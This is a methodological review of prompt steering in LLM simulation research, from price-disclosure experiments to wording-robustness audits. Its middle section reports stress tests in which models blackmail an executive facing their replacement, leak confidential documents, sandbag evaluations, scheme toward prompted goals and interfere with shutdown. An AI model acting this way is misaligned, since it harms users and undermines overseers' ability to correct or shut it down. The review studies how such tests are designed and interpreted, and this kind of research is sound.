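Gui and Toubia told the model in their blinded prompt that it was a customer. In their disclosing prompt, they told it that it was "an expert in predicting customer behavior" and that the price in a survey had been drawn at random from a stated range. They also said that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the randomisation.

Disclosure reduced GPT-4o-mini's error from 0.532 to 0.397. It also helped every other OpenAI model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, with improvements of between 1 and more than 60 per cent. But even with disclosure, GPT-4o-mini missed the human purchase rate by about 40 percentage points on average. The blinded model missed by about 53 points, which is worse than guessing 50 per cent every time, since that guess can never miss by more than 50 points. The errors in the panel study were much lower, but that study used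 different human data and real people's profiles, so the figures don't show that background facts work better than disclosure.

Gui and Toubia then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the human survey answers. They divided the products into four groups, trained on three and tested on the fourth. In another round, they added 10,000 records of Amazon purchases to the training data. These records could only mislead the model, because they included no cases of a shopper deciding not to buy. The table gives the mean absolute error for each combination of prompts.

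| Training | Tested with the customer prompt | Tested with the disclosing prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey data, customer prompt | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey data, disclosing prompt | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon data, customer prompt | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon data, disclosing prompt | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Most of the reduction in error came from fine-tuning. Disclosure in both training and testing lowered the error further, from 0.134 to 0.113, a modest gain for almost no extra effort. The benefit of disclosure was clearer with the Amazon data, which raised the fully blinded model's error from 0.134 to 0.233 but the fully disclosed model's only from 0.113 to 0.120.

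Gui and Toubia conclude that disclosing the design helps the model separate experimental data from ordinary shopping records. But the Amazon examples also put the model in the role of a customer, so the two kinds of data looked alike in blinded training, and any distinctive heading on the survey data might have helped. A heading can't explain the 0.126 result, though, because that model was trained without the disclosing prompt and still did far better when the test used that prompt.

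These errors measure how closely the model matches each purchase rate, not how accurately it estimates the effect of a price change. A model can get the effect exactly right while overestimating the purchase rate by 10 points at every price, and get it wrong with smaller errors that run in opposite directions at low and high prices. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this general point in its title.

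### The change of role

The disclosing prompt explained the randomisation, changed the model's role from customer to forecaster, and supplied the range of prices. The prices ran from zero to twice the regular price, so the model could infer the regular price from the midpoint and work out whether the product was cheap or expensive. Any of these changes might have reduced the error.

Four prompts with the same price range would separate the effect of the role from the effect of the disclosure. They would use a customer and an expert, each with and without the statement that the price is random. Gui and Toubia compared only the uninformed customer with the informed expert.

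Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, tested something close to the informed customer. They repeated the grocery task and told the model it was taking part in a study that varied prices between 0 and 200 per cent of the regular price. GPT-4o produced the inverted U without this introduction, but with it, purchases started near 100 per cent at the lowest prices and fell to around 40 per cent at the highest. The introduction also corrected the curve in GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

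A falling curve therefore doesn't require a change of role. The change may still account for part of Gui and Toubia's gain, because Kong and colleagues compared the shapes of the curves without calculating errors, and they read the human curve off a published figure. Their prompt also revealed the price range, so their result doesn't show whether the model needed to know that the price was random or only what counted as a normal price.

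The models' written reasoning offers some evidence about the mechanism. GPT-4o treated a price of zero as a likely mistake and declined to buy when the design was not disclosed, but took the product to be free when it was. This fits Gui and Toubia's account, although a model's written reasons can omit what influenced its answer, as happened with the judges that rarely mentioned the misleading labels.

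The model in Kong and colleagues' study could instead have produced the falling curve by working out what the researcher expected. They told a participant that the study varied the price and recorded purchases, and nearly every model has been trained on text saying that people buy less when prices rise. Gui and Toubia's prompt has the same weakness. It disclosed the randomisation but not the expected result, unlike prompts that name the psychological effect, such as some of those in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. However, the expected result of a price experiment is easy to guess.

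Two harder games in the study by Kong and colleagues are a better test because the human result is less obvious. In one, participants learn how long the wait for a product is, then decide whether to order it without knowing its quality. In one condition, some of the other buyers know the quality, so a queue is a good sign and an empty queue is a bad one, and people respond to this. When the prompt described both conditions, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 reproduced the human pattern, but GPT-4o and Claude 4.0 Sonnet did not. In a crowdfunding game, GPT-4o showed the reverse of the human effect whether or not the prompt disclosed the design. Describing the design evidently doesn't reveal the human result to every model, and it doesn't always make a model's behavior match people's.

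GPT-4o matched people in these games only when the prompt also told it how to reason. In the queue game, the prompt told it to consider what "the observable cue suggests" and update its belief. The original finding was that people treat the queue as a clue to quality, so this comes close to telling the model to produce the result. The game can run without the instruction, but the full effect then disappears, so the instruction counts as steering under the PIMMUR coding rule. For published experiments, Kong and colleagues derive such instructions from the theory behind the human result, so a simulation built that way can't test the theory.

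### Forecasters and blinded participants

Telling the model how the experiment is designed mostly doesn't conflict with blinding when the model is used as a forecaster, because blinding is meant for participants. The forecaster predicts what uninformed people will do, and a human expert with the same job would also want to know how the survey worked. Gui and Toubia even tell the model in their prompt that the customer is blind to the design.

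A forecast is a different kind of evidence, however, because a forecaster, like Orne's outsiders, may guess the result from the procedure alone. A correct forecast is therefore weak evidence of how shoppers decide, and no evidence of how the model itself would behave in the shop. Forecasts are useful if they keep matching human data. A researcher who wants to know whether overuse spreads among twenty agents at an allotment needs agents that act, and the argument for neutral prompts still applies to those agents.

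Some prompts cast the model as both participant and forecaster. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* told the model that it was an "expert role-player" taking part in a group decision, and that its job was to predict what a particular person would say next. If a researcher added the experimental design to that prompt, an auditor could defend the addition as information for a forecaster or reject it as a leak to a participant.

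A prompt can reveal some of the design while the model still plays a participant. In *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026), the model plays an H&M customer who sees a list of prices for one pair of jeans and gives a probability of buying at each. The list shows the range of prices, and because all the answers come in one reply, the model has less opportunity to imagine a different shop for each price. The list also makes it clear that the researcher is varying the price.

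Survey researchers have had the same problem with people. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Those who read that it was a democracy were more likely to believe that it had been rich and allied with the United States ten years earlier. Asking people to think about the case in the abstract didn't help. Giving them more facts mainly corrected the beliefs those facts covered and closely related ones.

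A random event inside the story worked best. In this version, an officer shot the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survived, and the country remained a democracy, or died, and the army took over. Because the outcome depended on the path of a bullet, it gave readers little information about the country's wealth or alliances, and readers given different outcomes held much more similar beliefs about most background features. They learned that chance had decided the outcome, but not what the researchers wanted to find out.

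The grocery prompt could use the same device: "The shop is testing a till that sets each price at random, anywhere from nothing to twice the usual amount." The model would still play a customer, and a low price would no longer suggest that the juice was about to expire. The wording needs care, because readers can draw conclusions even from a random outcome. When Dafoe and colleagues described a lottery for childcare places, some differences in background beliefs remained, possibly because people who read that they had lost assumed that the firm offered few places. The till also changes the situation under study, since a customer who knows that prices are random may decide to come back tomorrow in the hope of a lower one.

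## The case for deliberate steering in stress tests and mechanism studies

A prompt that tells a simulated customer a randomly chosen price leaves the decision open. Some researchers deliberately steer the model much more strongly, because a neutral prompt would not answer their question. In a stress test, they want to know whether a behaviour can occur at all, so they create the conditions most likely to produce it. Researchers running a mechanism study want to know what happens if agents have a certain trait, so they have to assign it.

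### Assigned traits and the public goods game

The PIMMUR paper accepts much of this argument. It applies its criteria to studies that test whether human social behaviour arises spontaneously in models, and to studies that use models to learn what influences people. It does not apply them to projects that engineer a group of agents to behave in a chosen way, because their researchers don't claim that the behaviour was spontaneous.

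Where the criteria do apply, whether an assigned trait violates them depends on the research question. *The PIMMUR Principles* illustrates this with the public goods game. In a simple version, four players each receive 10 coins and decide how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Everyone finishes with 20 coins if all four give everything, and with 10 if nobody gives. But each coin returns only half a coin to the player who gave it, so a player who keeps everything while the other three give everything finishes with 25.

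Telling most of the agents that they are highly selfish is correct in a study of how selfish players behave, but it is a fault in a study of how agents play this game in general, because it largely determines the result.

The researcher may use the prompt to assign the premise but not the conclusion. Suppose the question is whether generous players stop giving when selfish ones join. The researcher can make one player selfish, then two, then three, but can't tell the others to "stop giving if someone takes advantage of you". The finding also has to go beyond the assigned trait. Selfish agents give little by definition, but the prompt doesn't determine how soon the others stop giving.

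The PIMMUR team makes the same distinction in studies of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards a number seen earlier. The prompt may contain the number, but adding "pay attention to this item" is a violation. Evacuation simulations may likewise give agents particular human characteristics, because the researcher wants to study the effects of those characteristics.

A researcher whose agents turned out selfish could exploit the rule by relabelling a general study as a study of selfish players. Registering the question in advance would prevent this. The auditor models may also have applied the rule too strictly. Only 13.3 per cent of simulations of hidden-role games passed Minimal-Control, although the rules of such games often require some players to deceive the others.

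### Why a stress test needs pressure

Neutral prompts can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model threatens its user in one conversation out of 10,000. A researcher who runs a neutral prompt 100 times has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a threat, while a company that handles a million conversations a day would see about 100.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied unsanctioned behaviour, in which a model acts against norms or against what people intended. Their first scenarios typically produced no cases, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared.

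A successful stress test is an existence proof, because one genuine case refutes the claim that a model never does something. Developers train their models not to blackmail people. If a model blackmails someone in even one scenario without being told to, the training has a gap that the developer can study, even if the scenario is far-fetched.

The prompt may apply pressure, but it must not order the behaviour, or the case shows only that the model obeys. An explicit order such as "blackmail him" is easy to spot. It is harder to judge whether a prompt orders the behaviour when it tells the model to reach a goal no matter what but doesn't say how.

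### The critique from the UK AI Security Institute

Researchers use "scheming" to mean the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. In July 2025, Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued that much of the evidence for scheming could come from how researchers had set up their tests.

One of their targets was *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, by Meinke and colleagues. The prompt gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and included the instruction "Nothing else matters. Make sure you achieve YOUR goal at all costs". The model then received information showing that its developers wanted something else, and it had an opportunity to act unethically, which models sometimes took. But the phrase "at all costs" gives a model some reason to treat the unethical action as what the user asked for.

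The title of that paper claims only a capability, but the abstract says that models "readily engage in such behaviours", which sounds like a tendency. Scheurer and colleagues were more careful about their test, in which a model under pressure traded on an insider tip and misled its manager. They called the result an existence proof and declined to draw conclusions about how likely the behaviour was in practice.

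Summerfield and colleagues also object to scenarios that give the model no harmless way to reach its goal. They argue that if blackmail is the only way to succeed, a high rate of blackmail is weak evidence of what the model would do in a less contrived situation.

Their clearest example of a poor control comes from *AI Sandbagging*, by van der Weij and colleagues. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. One prompt told the model to give a wrong answer if a correct one might provide dangerous information, and the control prompt told it to answer correctly. The model gave more wrong answers when told to, as any model that follows instructions would.

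The result is still useful because it suggests that a dishonest developer could make a model hide dangerous knowledge during an inspection, but it doesn't show that models do this of their own accord. Meinke and colleagues came closer to testing whether they do. They gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and compared its scores with and without a note that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. It did worse with the note. The note gave the model a reason to fail without ordering it to, although the goal still came from the prompt.

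In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) tested four models with and without explicit prompting to scheme, which helps separate what a model can do on request from what it does unasked.

### Two desserts

Summerfield and colleagues propose a control that uses conflicting prompts without a threatening scenario. In many safety tests, a model receives one instruction and then something that conflicts with it, such as an order to answer as many questions as possible and an order to shut down. If the model responds inconsistently, researchers may report that it tried to avoid being shut down. In the control, a prompt could tell the model to recommend dessert A but also mention that dessert B is better. Nobody would interpret an occasional recommendation of B as a danger to humanity.

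For the control, researchers would run both versions many times. If the model departs from its instructions equally often in both, the conflict alone could explain the result, without assuming that the model wants to survive. If it departs more often when the order is to shut down, something about shutdown affects its behavior. Summerfield and colleagues call the dessert case formally equivalent to many scheming results, but they did not run the comparison.

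"Formally equivalent" is too strong for some tests. In the dessert prompt, an instruction conflicts with a fact, whereas in the shutdown prompt, two instructions conflict with each other. In a closer match, a simulated waiter would receive an instruction to describe all ten desserts on the menu and, after the third, an instruction to stop at once. Even then, equal rates would not rule out a real tendency to resist shutdown, because a model's safety training might suppress that tendency just enough to hide it.

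The control also can't show that the behaviour is harmless. A model that ignores instructions about shutdowns as often as instructions about desserts is still unreliable about shutdowns. Summerfield and colleagues reply to a related objection, that the mere ability to scheme creates a serious risk. They accept that it creates some risk but consider it less worrying in a fully compliant model, because "you can tell them what to do". This is reassuring only if the people writing the prompts are careful and mean well. Someone could write "at all costs" out of enthusiasm, without considering how a model might act on it.

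### Anthropic's runs without a goal

Summerfield and colleagues criticised the blackmail experiment in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published a month earlier. The model played an email assistant at an invented company. It read that an executive was about to have it replaced and was also having an affair.

Anthropic disclosed that its researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave. They wrote the prompts to imply that other employees had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the board was out of reach, but no prompt told a model to blackmail anyone. They wanted misbehaviour to take one form so they could count it and compare models. They said they knew of no case of such misbehaviour in real use.

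In the main experiment, the prompt also told the model to serve American interests, a goal the company was abandoning. To find out whether this goal caused the blackmail, Anthropic removed it and told the model that its replacement would have the same priorities. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs that ended in blackmail for six of the sixteen models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Goal conflict and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only |
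| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |

The objection about goal prompts largely fails for Claude Opus 4, which nearly always resorted to blackmail without one, but it holds for GPT-4.1, which stopped blackmailing. Testing only one of these models would have led a researcher to the wrong conclusion about the other. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goal sentence, because Anthropic also removed the conflict with the company.

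No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflict, so the affair and the access to email were not enough to cause blackmail. Because every version of the prompt also asked the model to deliberate about its next steps, that request alone can't explain the difference between the versions. But it may have increased the effect of the threat, just as the order to go along with the neighbours could only have an effect if there were neighbours.

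Anthropic's best evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not simply following instructions is that it blackmailed in 37 per cent of runs even when the prompt told it not to use personal affairs as leverage, down from 96 per cent without that rule. The model still had the goal of serving American interests, so one could describe this as a choice between two instructions, but that is a weak justification for blackmail.

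The wording of the goal had a large effect too. In a related test, Claude Opus 4 had the chance to leak confidential documents to a competitor. Anthropic gave it eight goals, each at odds with the plans of the company in the scenario. It leaked the documents in 84 per cent of runs when the goal was individual autonomy and in 2 per cent when the goal was to put ethical principles first. Both figures show that the model can leak documents, but neither measures how often it does so in general.

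Press reports can blur that difference. Fortune (2025) wrote that the research aimed to show the behaviour was "typical across top models in the industry". The behaviour was typical of these models in this scenario, but a reader could easily think the sentence describes everyday use.

### Did unclear instructions cause resistance to shutdown?

A dispute later in 2025 was about a single point of wording. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a short series of arithmetic problems and warned them partway through that the machine was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on, even when the prompt had asked them to allow a shutdown whether or not they had finished the problems.

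Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the instructions were ambiguous because they told the model both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, without making clear which took priority. When they rewrote the prompt to give the shutdown priority over everything else, the model stopped resisting.

In a course project published by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, a participant repeated both versions with OpenAI's o4-mini. With Palisade's wording, the model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent of Palisade's own 1,000 runs. With the clarified wording, it resisted in none of 100 runs, although a true rate of up to about 3 per cent could still produce that result.

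The result is evidence against a strong drive to survive, because a clearer sentence should not be able to switch off such a drive. But the clarified prompt also steers the model, in the opposite direction. If a model obeys an order to put shutdown first, that shows it can follow the order but doesn't show how it would behave without it. The project also changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the problems at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered.

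Ambiguity also doesn't entirely excuse the original behaviour. Palisade's prompt asked the model to accept the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and most people would understand that they should. Ambiguity explains why a model might put the arithmetic first, but users often give unclear instructions.

### Varying one factor at a time

Järviniemi and colleagues, who also work at the UK AI Security Institute, offer a way to steer a model and still learn which part of the prompt caused its behaviour. They chose twelve factors, including whether the prompt gave the model a goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, whether the model faced replacement, and whether the prompt discouraged misbehaviour. They built eleven scenarios in which they could vary most of these factors independently, then set the factors at random in 628,653 runs with 23 models.

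They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of misbehaviour:

log odds = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here b is the starting level for a given model and scenario, and each c is the contribution of one factor. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A factor that doubles the odds raises a rate of 5 per cent to almost 10, or a rate of 33 per cent to 50. Using odds lets us compare effects between scenarios where misbehaviour is rare and those where it is common.

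Instructions to pursue a goal were among the largest influences, along with goal conflicts, instructions against misbehaviour, and instructions about acting independently. Where a goal instruction or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased misbehaviour in 92 per cent of cases. This supports Summerfield and colleagues' suspicion that goal prompts cause much of the misbehaviour. It also supports the stress testers, because the effect recurred across many models and scenarios. But the equation only adds the factors together, so it would miss wording that has an effect only in combination with something else.

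A high rate of unsanctioned behavior can still have an innocent explanation. In one scenario, a user asked for an email opposing a purchase, and the newest Claude models in the study almost always sent it unless the prompt set up a goal conflict. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification. The scoring counted this as unsanctioned, though it isn't obviously a sign of bad intentions.

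Their method also deals with a problem in stress testing that they call circular analysis. Suppose a researcher writes 40 versions of a scenario in which the model faces replacement, and the model misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs whichever version it gets. With 20 runs of each, at least one version will very probably show a rate of 15 per cent or more by luck. If the researcher keeps that version, deletes the threat of replacement and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5 per cent, making it look as though the threat caused the misbehaviour.

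Rerunning the winning version before deleting anything would show whether its result was partly luck. But the researcher may also have tuned the rest of the wording to work with the threat, so Järviniemi and colleagues judged each revision on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. Anthropic tuned its scenario on two Claude models, so the exact size of its effects should be treated with some caution. However, luck can't explain a fall from 86 per cent to zero in samples of 100, and the scenario also worked on models it hadn't been tuned on.

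### What a steered prompt can support

The table uses the blackmail experiment to separate four claims that reports of stress tests often run together.

| Claim | Example | Can a steered prompt support it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility | Claude Opus 4 can resort to blackmail without an order to do so. | Yes, if the prompt doesn't order the behaviour |
| Conditional effect | In this scenario, a threat of replacement raises its rate of blackmail from 0 to 86 per cent. | Yes, if the two versions differ only in the threat |
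| Spontaneous tendency | Claude Opus 4 is inclined to blackmail people. | No, because this requires runs without the pressure |
| Frequency in use | One conversation in a million ends in blackmail. | No, because this requires records of real use |

How often a model misbehaves in use depends on how often each situation arises and how often the model misbehaves in it. A stress test estimates only the second number, and only for a situation that the researcher chose because that number was high. If a situation like Anthropic's arose once in ten million conversations, a 96 per cent blackmail rate would add about one case per ten million conversations.

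In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected more than 183,420 transcripts posted on X and identified 698 scheming-related incidents outside the laboratory between October 2025 and March 2026. This broad category includes cases in which a model acted against its user's wishes without hiding it. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in scheming probably doesn't account for the whole increase.

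These incidents show that some of the behaviours seen in stress tests also occur when no researcher has written the prompt. They don't show how often the behaviours occur either, because people post the conversations that alarm them and nobody counts the uneventful ones. Users' prompts can steer a model too, so each transcript needs the same check as an experiment before it counts as evidence of a spontaneous tendency.

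## The case for testing many wordings instead of judging one

Most of the checks described so far require someone to read a prompt and predict how it will affect a model. Some researchers doubt that anyone can do this reliably. Lin describes experiments on moral dilemmas in which changing "Respond with one word only" to "Can you respond with one word only?" altered the models' judgements, and relabelling the options reversed many of those judgements. An auditor would have approved both sentences as formatting instructions.

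A more radical claim is that no wording is neutral. Every prompt has a length, a tone and a layout, so researchers can never observe a model's behaviour without the influence of these features. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested models for cognitive biases with prompts at several levels of detail. Extra detail improved resistance by up to 14.9 per cent for availability bias, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. But it weakened resistance to another bias by up to 8.8 per cent, so the results do not identify one level of detail as neutral.

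Supporters of neutral prompts can accept this and still delete an instruction to follow the crowd, because it obviously causes crowd-following. But they have to measure the influence of the remaining text rather than assume it is small.

### Scatter and push

Wording can distort a result in two ways. Harmless rewording scatters results up and down without any pattern. A steering instruction pushes them in one direction. A rough equation keeps the two apart:

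measured result = tendency + push + shift from this wording + chance

Here, a model's tendency means its average over all reasonable wordings that contain no steering. Running the same prompt more times reduces the error due to chance, and testing more wordings reduces the error due to the choice of wording, but neither reduces a bias that all the wordings share.

### Why a thousand runs of one prompt are not enough

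In an invented example, a researcher writes five versions of the car park prompt with the same facts and no instruction to agree, and runs each version 1,000 times. The simulated residents vote "yes" in 43, 47, 57, 61 and 67 per cent of runs, an average of 55 per cent.

The distances from the average are −12, −8, 2, 6 and 12. Their squares sum to 392, and dividing by four (one less than the number of wordings) gives a variance of 98. A small part of this is chance. A single yes-or-no answer has a variance of p × (100 − p), where p is the percentage of "yes" votes, which averages about 2,400 here. Averaging 1,000 runs reduces this to 2.4. Subtracting 2.4 from 98 leaves about 96 as the variance between wordings. Its square root is about 10, so a typical wording differs from the overall average by about 10 points.

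If B is the variance between wordings and W the variance within one wording, an average over k wordings with n runs each has a variance of

B / k + W / (k × n).

The table applies this formula to three ways of running the experiment. The errors are in percentage points and combine as squares, so they don't simply add up.

| Design | Error from the choice of wording | Error from chance | Combined error |
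| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 wording, 1,000 runs | 9.8 | 1.5 | 9.9 |
| 1 wording, 100,000 runs | 9.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| 20 wordings, 50 runs each | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

A researcher who had used only the last of the five versions would have reported 67 per cent, with a margin of about 3 points either way, and could not have learned from the data that another wording gives 43 per cent. Lin distinguishes two kinds of reliability, using terms from psychological testing. A thousand runs of one prompt measure test-retest reliability, which is the stability of a score when researchers repeat the same test, but not parallel-forms reliability, which is its stability across equivalent versions.

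An experiment compares two conditions, so the researcher should use every wording in both and calculate the effect separately for each wording. If a wording shifts the answers equally in both conditions, the shift cancels out. The variance that matters is therefore the variance of the effect across wordings, which may be much smaller or larger than the variance of the "yes" votes.

### One persona in three layouts

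In their May 2026 paper, Ye and colleagues measured how much wording matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives 5 and the other nothing. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same competitive persona written as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. The model played 30 games of ten rounds in each condition.

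When two such agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. Against a program that always cooperated, agents with the table earned 2 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. Cooperating with that program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the paragraph agents must have cooperated in almost every round and the table agents in almost none.

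The effect depended on the model. Switching the persona from a paragraph to a list moved Claude Haiku 4.5 by about 77 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 36 and DeepSeek-V3.2 by 1. A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the layout of a persona hardly matters.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extended these tests in October. It prints the personas in full, and the two versions differ slightly in wording as well as layout. The paragraph version describes a participant "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff", while the list version has the command "Maximize your long-term payoff". Some of the effect may come from the firmer tone. A finding that GPT-5.2 is cooperative would still be in doubt, since few researchers would expect such a small change to matter so much.

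In the October games, GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98.2 per cent with the paragraph to 23.0 per cent with the list. When it played against four simple programs instead of another language model, the same change moved cooperation by only 27.1 points on average. The difference probably arises because two models playing each other both read the record of each defection before the next round, and that provokes another defection. Interaction also magnified the effect in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it in DeepSeek-V3.2. Testing wordings on one agent at a time can therefore underestimate or overestimate their effect in a group.

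Other changes had less influence. Describing the game in moral terms or in terms of risk shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19.3 points, and changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds shifted it by up to 6.2 points.

### When the simulation itself changes

Both papers also cover a simulated social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions discuss the regulation of AI. In October, the team rewrote the agents' personas from bullet points to prose. GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action, such as a reply or a repost, in 99.7 per cent of matched decisions, but the same target in only 55.1 per cent. The second figure exaggerates the effect of the rewrite, because the team counted decisions without a target as mismatches and two runs of an identical prompt would also differ somewhat. Still, prose made the agents engage more often with agents in other opinion groups, by 5.15 percentage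 points (95 per cent interval 4.22 to 6.07), and chance is unlikely to explain this increase.

The team then changed the design of the simulation. In all four model families, changing the probability that an agent was active in a given round altered how much agents interacted with like-minded others. Changing how many past rounds agents could see had an effect on this in three of the four.

For GPT-5.2, these October results partly contradict those from May. The team measured the preference for like-minded contacts on a scale where 0 means random mixing and 1 means contact only within groups. In May, showing agents ten posts instead of five raised the score by 0.030, and the activity setting had no significant effect. In October, the estimated effect of the number of posts was 0.001, while the activity setting shifted the score by 0.068. A stricter statistical test can't explain why the effect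 of the number of posts shrank, but a change in the set-up could. The discrepancy suggests that robustness audits need repeating too.

### The TRAILS audit

Ye and colleagues drew up TRAILS, a Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations, to help researchers decide what to vary. It lists five ways to change how a prompt presents a fixed set-up and eight ways to change the set-up itself.

| What changes | Dimension | Example |
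| --- | --- | --- |
| Presentation | Format | Prose or bullet points |
| Presentation | Order and place of instructions | System message or user message |
| Presentation | Wording and labels | "Agent A" or "Alice" |
| Presentation | Display of the history | Transcript or summary |
| Presentation | Sequence of the interaction | Which agent speaks first |
| Set-up | Model | Model family, temperature |
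| Set-up | Agent specification | Age, ideology, goals |
| Set-up | Beliefs and reasoning | Rules for changing one's mind |
| Set-up | Memory | What agents forget |
| Set-up | Interaction rules | Actions available to agents |
| Set-up | Interventions | Timing of a moderator's warning |
| Set-up | Environment | Who is connected to whom |
| Set-up | Population | Number and mix of agents |

Some of the proposed presentation changes also change the meaning. For instance, the team suggests replacing "Left" with "Democrat", but many people on the left are not Democrats. If the result changes, the model may have responded sensibly to different information.

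An accompanying audit card sets out five steps. Applied to the allotment study, they would look like this.

1. State the claim and what has to survive, for example that agents take more water after reading that others did.
2. List the changes to test, and decide whether each is relevant to the claim. The layout of the water log is irrelevant, whereas a fine for overuse is relevant.
3. Register the alternatives, models, number of runs and criterion for success before looking at any results.
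4. Report the size and uncertainty of every shift. A shift can be statistically significant and still leave the claim intact.
5. Classify the claim as robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

Ye and colleagues classify stable cooperation by GPT-5.2 as implementation-sensitive because it depends on the layout of a persona, which should be irrelevant. Their echo chamber finding is scope-limited. When they linked more like-minded agents at the start, interactions within opinion groups rose from 46.2 to 54.2 per cent of the total. Network structure is a real feature of society, so a researcher can keep the claim but must state which networks it covers. Ye and colleagues add that a test without a significant shift doesn't prove robustness.

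The second step still requires some of the judgement that this approach was supposed to replace, because someone has to read each change and decide whether it should matter. This is easier than predicting the model's behaviour, but a researcher with a fragile result could call an inconvenient change relevant and report a narrower claim instead of reporting that the result is an artefact.

Another objection is that testing many wordings takes too many simulations. With three options for each of the 13 dimensions, there are nearly 1.6 million combinations. Changing one dimension at a time requires only 27 set-ups, or 3,240 simulations if each of four models runs each set-up 30 times, but it misses changes that matter only in combination. Järviniemi and colleagues avoided this choice in their study of unsanctioned behaviour by drawing combinations at random. Ye and colleagues would require a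 modest audit for a study that only suggests a hypothesis, a stronger one for a claim about causes, and the most demanding one for advice on policy.

### Trying prompts until one works

Because model outputs are sensitive to wording, researchers can also adjust a prompt until the model gives a desirable output, a practice called prompt-hacking. *Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025) compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers adjust their data or analysis until a result becomes statistically significant. The paper uses the name PARKing (Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes) for systematically changing prompts until the results fit an existing hypothesis.

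They are mainly concerned with the use of language models to analyse data, and their advice is mostly "just don't do it". Researchers who study the model itself can't follow that advice, but they face the same danger. Suppose an effect is normally distributed across wordings, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. A researcher who tries ten wordings and picks the one with the largest effect will, on average, find an effect of about 15 points.

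Rerunning the winning prompt won't show whether the effect depends on its wording. If a stress-test scenario was chosen because of a lucky result, that result tends to weaken when researchers run it again, but an effect specific to one wording returns every time. Another laboratory could repeat the experiment with the same prompt and confirm the finding. It would have to test other wordings to discover that the average effect is zero.

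This can happen without dishonesty, because a researcher whose first prompt produces odd answers will naturally assume that the prompt is faulty, but is less likely to suspect one that produces the expected answers. *From Prompt Engineering to Prompt Science with Humans in the Loop* warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy in research that uses models to label text. It recommends involving at least two researchers, deciding what counts as a good answer before revising the prompt, and documenting the revisions. In a behavioural experiment, those criteria would have to be about whether the model understood the task. If a good answer were defined as the expected behaviour, following this procedure would still be prompt-hacking.

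The article also describes a difficulty with having a model write the alternative wordings. The researchers asked a Mistral model to reword each question five ways without changing its meaning. At first, only about half of the output was both close enough to the original and varied enough. More detailed instructions and two further rounds of revision raised this to at least 80 per cent. Researchers who don't check the rewordings could conclude that a result is sensitive to wording when it changed because the question's meaning did.

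### Fixing and publishing prompts

Preregistration, which the PIMMUR team used for its review, also makes it harder to select a prompt by its results. Kosch and Feger recommend registering the prompts along with the experimental procedure and documenting any later changes. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) did something similar on a small scale. It drew five test items for each of six cognitive biases from an existing collection and fixed all 30 before making any experimental calls to a model.

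It is better to register a set of wordings, with a rule for combining their results, than to register a single prompt. A registered prompt can still contain a steering instruction, and its result may be 10 points from the average across wordings. Researchers can also try out prompts privately and register the one that gave the best result, so it is better to disclose the pilot runs too.

Publishing every prompt in full lets others run tests the original team didn't. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. They reproduce their prompts word for word and disclose that an earlier version lacked some spaces between sentences and didn't state the 50 per cent chance of winning. Most models rated gains more intensely than equal losses under both versions, which is evidence that the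 correction didn't create the effect.

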